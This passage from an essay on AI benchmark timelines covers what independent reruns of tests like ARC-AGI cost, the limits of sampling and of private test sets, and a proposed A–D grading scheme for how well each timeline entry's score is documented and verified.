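Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning the tests in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their estimate excludes agentic tests, repeated runs, failed attempts and human marking, which would multiply the cost many times. But a timeline maker needs to check only the few scores on either side of a threshold. AIGazine puts GPT-5.4's cost on ARC-AGI-2 at less than $2 per task, so a run of 120 tasks would cost under $240, and five runs under $1,200. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's two headline runs cost about $45,000. Independent checks are therefore least affordable on agentic tests, where the setup can change a score most.

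Testing a sample of the tasks would save money, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. For a timeline, whether a sample is enough depends on the size of the difference it must detect. A random sample of 30 tasks has a standard error of 5.5 points at a score of 90%, so it can reveal that a claim is 20 points too high but cannot reliably distinguish a score of 91% from one of 89%.

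If a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer rerun tests on it, whatever their budget. Some models, such as the early version of o3, were never available to the public. Testers who save a model's answers can regrade them if the answer key changes, as Epoch AI did for one FrontierMath problem, but they can't use those answers to find out how the model would have scored with a different setup.

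Private test sets such as FrontierMath's are hard for outsiders to check, and publishing the models' answers could reveal the questions. An owner can reduce this problem without releasing the tasks by reporting how many of them reviewers audited, how many they found faulty, and how scores changed after the repairs.

Another option is for a neutral body to hold the tasks. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes such a service, which NIST started in July 2026. Organisations supply original data, NIST tests models on it in a closed environment, and participants receive the results. The program starts with models that process images and text in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet cover the benchmarks on popular timelines. A timeline maker could use the results only if NIST or the participants published them.

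Developers also have reasons to keep the record incomplete. Publishing a detailed scaffold may help competitors, and a full list of settings makes an unfair comparison easier to spot. Reuel and colleagues add that earlier documentation schemes found few users because they asked people to enter the same information repeatedly, so their own tool extracts what it can from existing sources. These reasons do not apply equally to every field. A temperature or token limit reveals little about how a company built its model and takes seconds to write down.

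Companies disclose some weaknesses when they expect others to find them. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score with a warning about memorization, and that Anthropic did something similar for Claude Opus 4.7. If widely read trackers showed which settings were missing next to each score, developers would have a stronger reason to supply them.

### Grades for incomplete entries

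Few existing entries could meet the full standard. Leaving out the rest would make the timeline very short and exclude models that only their developers could test. A grade for each entry would show readers how far they can rely on its date.

| Grade | What the entry has | How to give the date |
|---|---|---|
| A | All eight items, a rule fixed before the crossing, an evaluator independent of the model's developer, and answers or logs that anyone can check | As an interval |
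| B | An independent evaluator, a known edition and the main settings, but a later rule or data that outsiders cannot inspect | As an interval, with the missing items |
| C | A score from the developer alone, or a dispute about who tested the model | As a provisional interval |
| D | No known edition or evaluator, or only a copied score | No date |

The 90% entry for ARC-AGI-2 would get a B, because ARC Prize tested the model but the rule was chosen after the scores were known. An 85% entry based on GPT-5.5's score and a 95% entry based on OpenAI's figure would each get a C. AI Stats' 80% entry for o1-mini would get a D. An entry for a past crossing can get an A only if someone published the rule at the time, so timeline makers who want better entries for today's unsaturated benchmarks need to choose their rules now.

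Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades because they want to make omissions visible without enforcing a particular standard. A single letter can hide large differences in documentation. For example, a developer's fully documented score and a bare claim in a launch post would both get a C, so the timeline should list the missing items beside each grade. A low grade means that readers have less evidence for the date, not that the date is wrong.

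Grades should change as evidence arrives. If ARC Prize confirmed that it had verified GPT-5.5's 85.0%, the 85% entry would rise from C to B, and its interval would be February to 23 April. If it turned out that only OpenAI had run the test, a timeline restricted to verified scores would keep the wider interval of February to July. Either way, the log would keep the earlier grade so that people who had cited the old entry could see what had changed.
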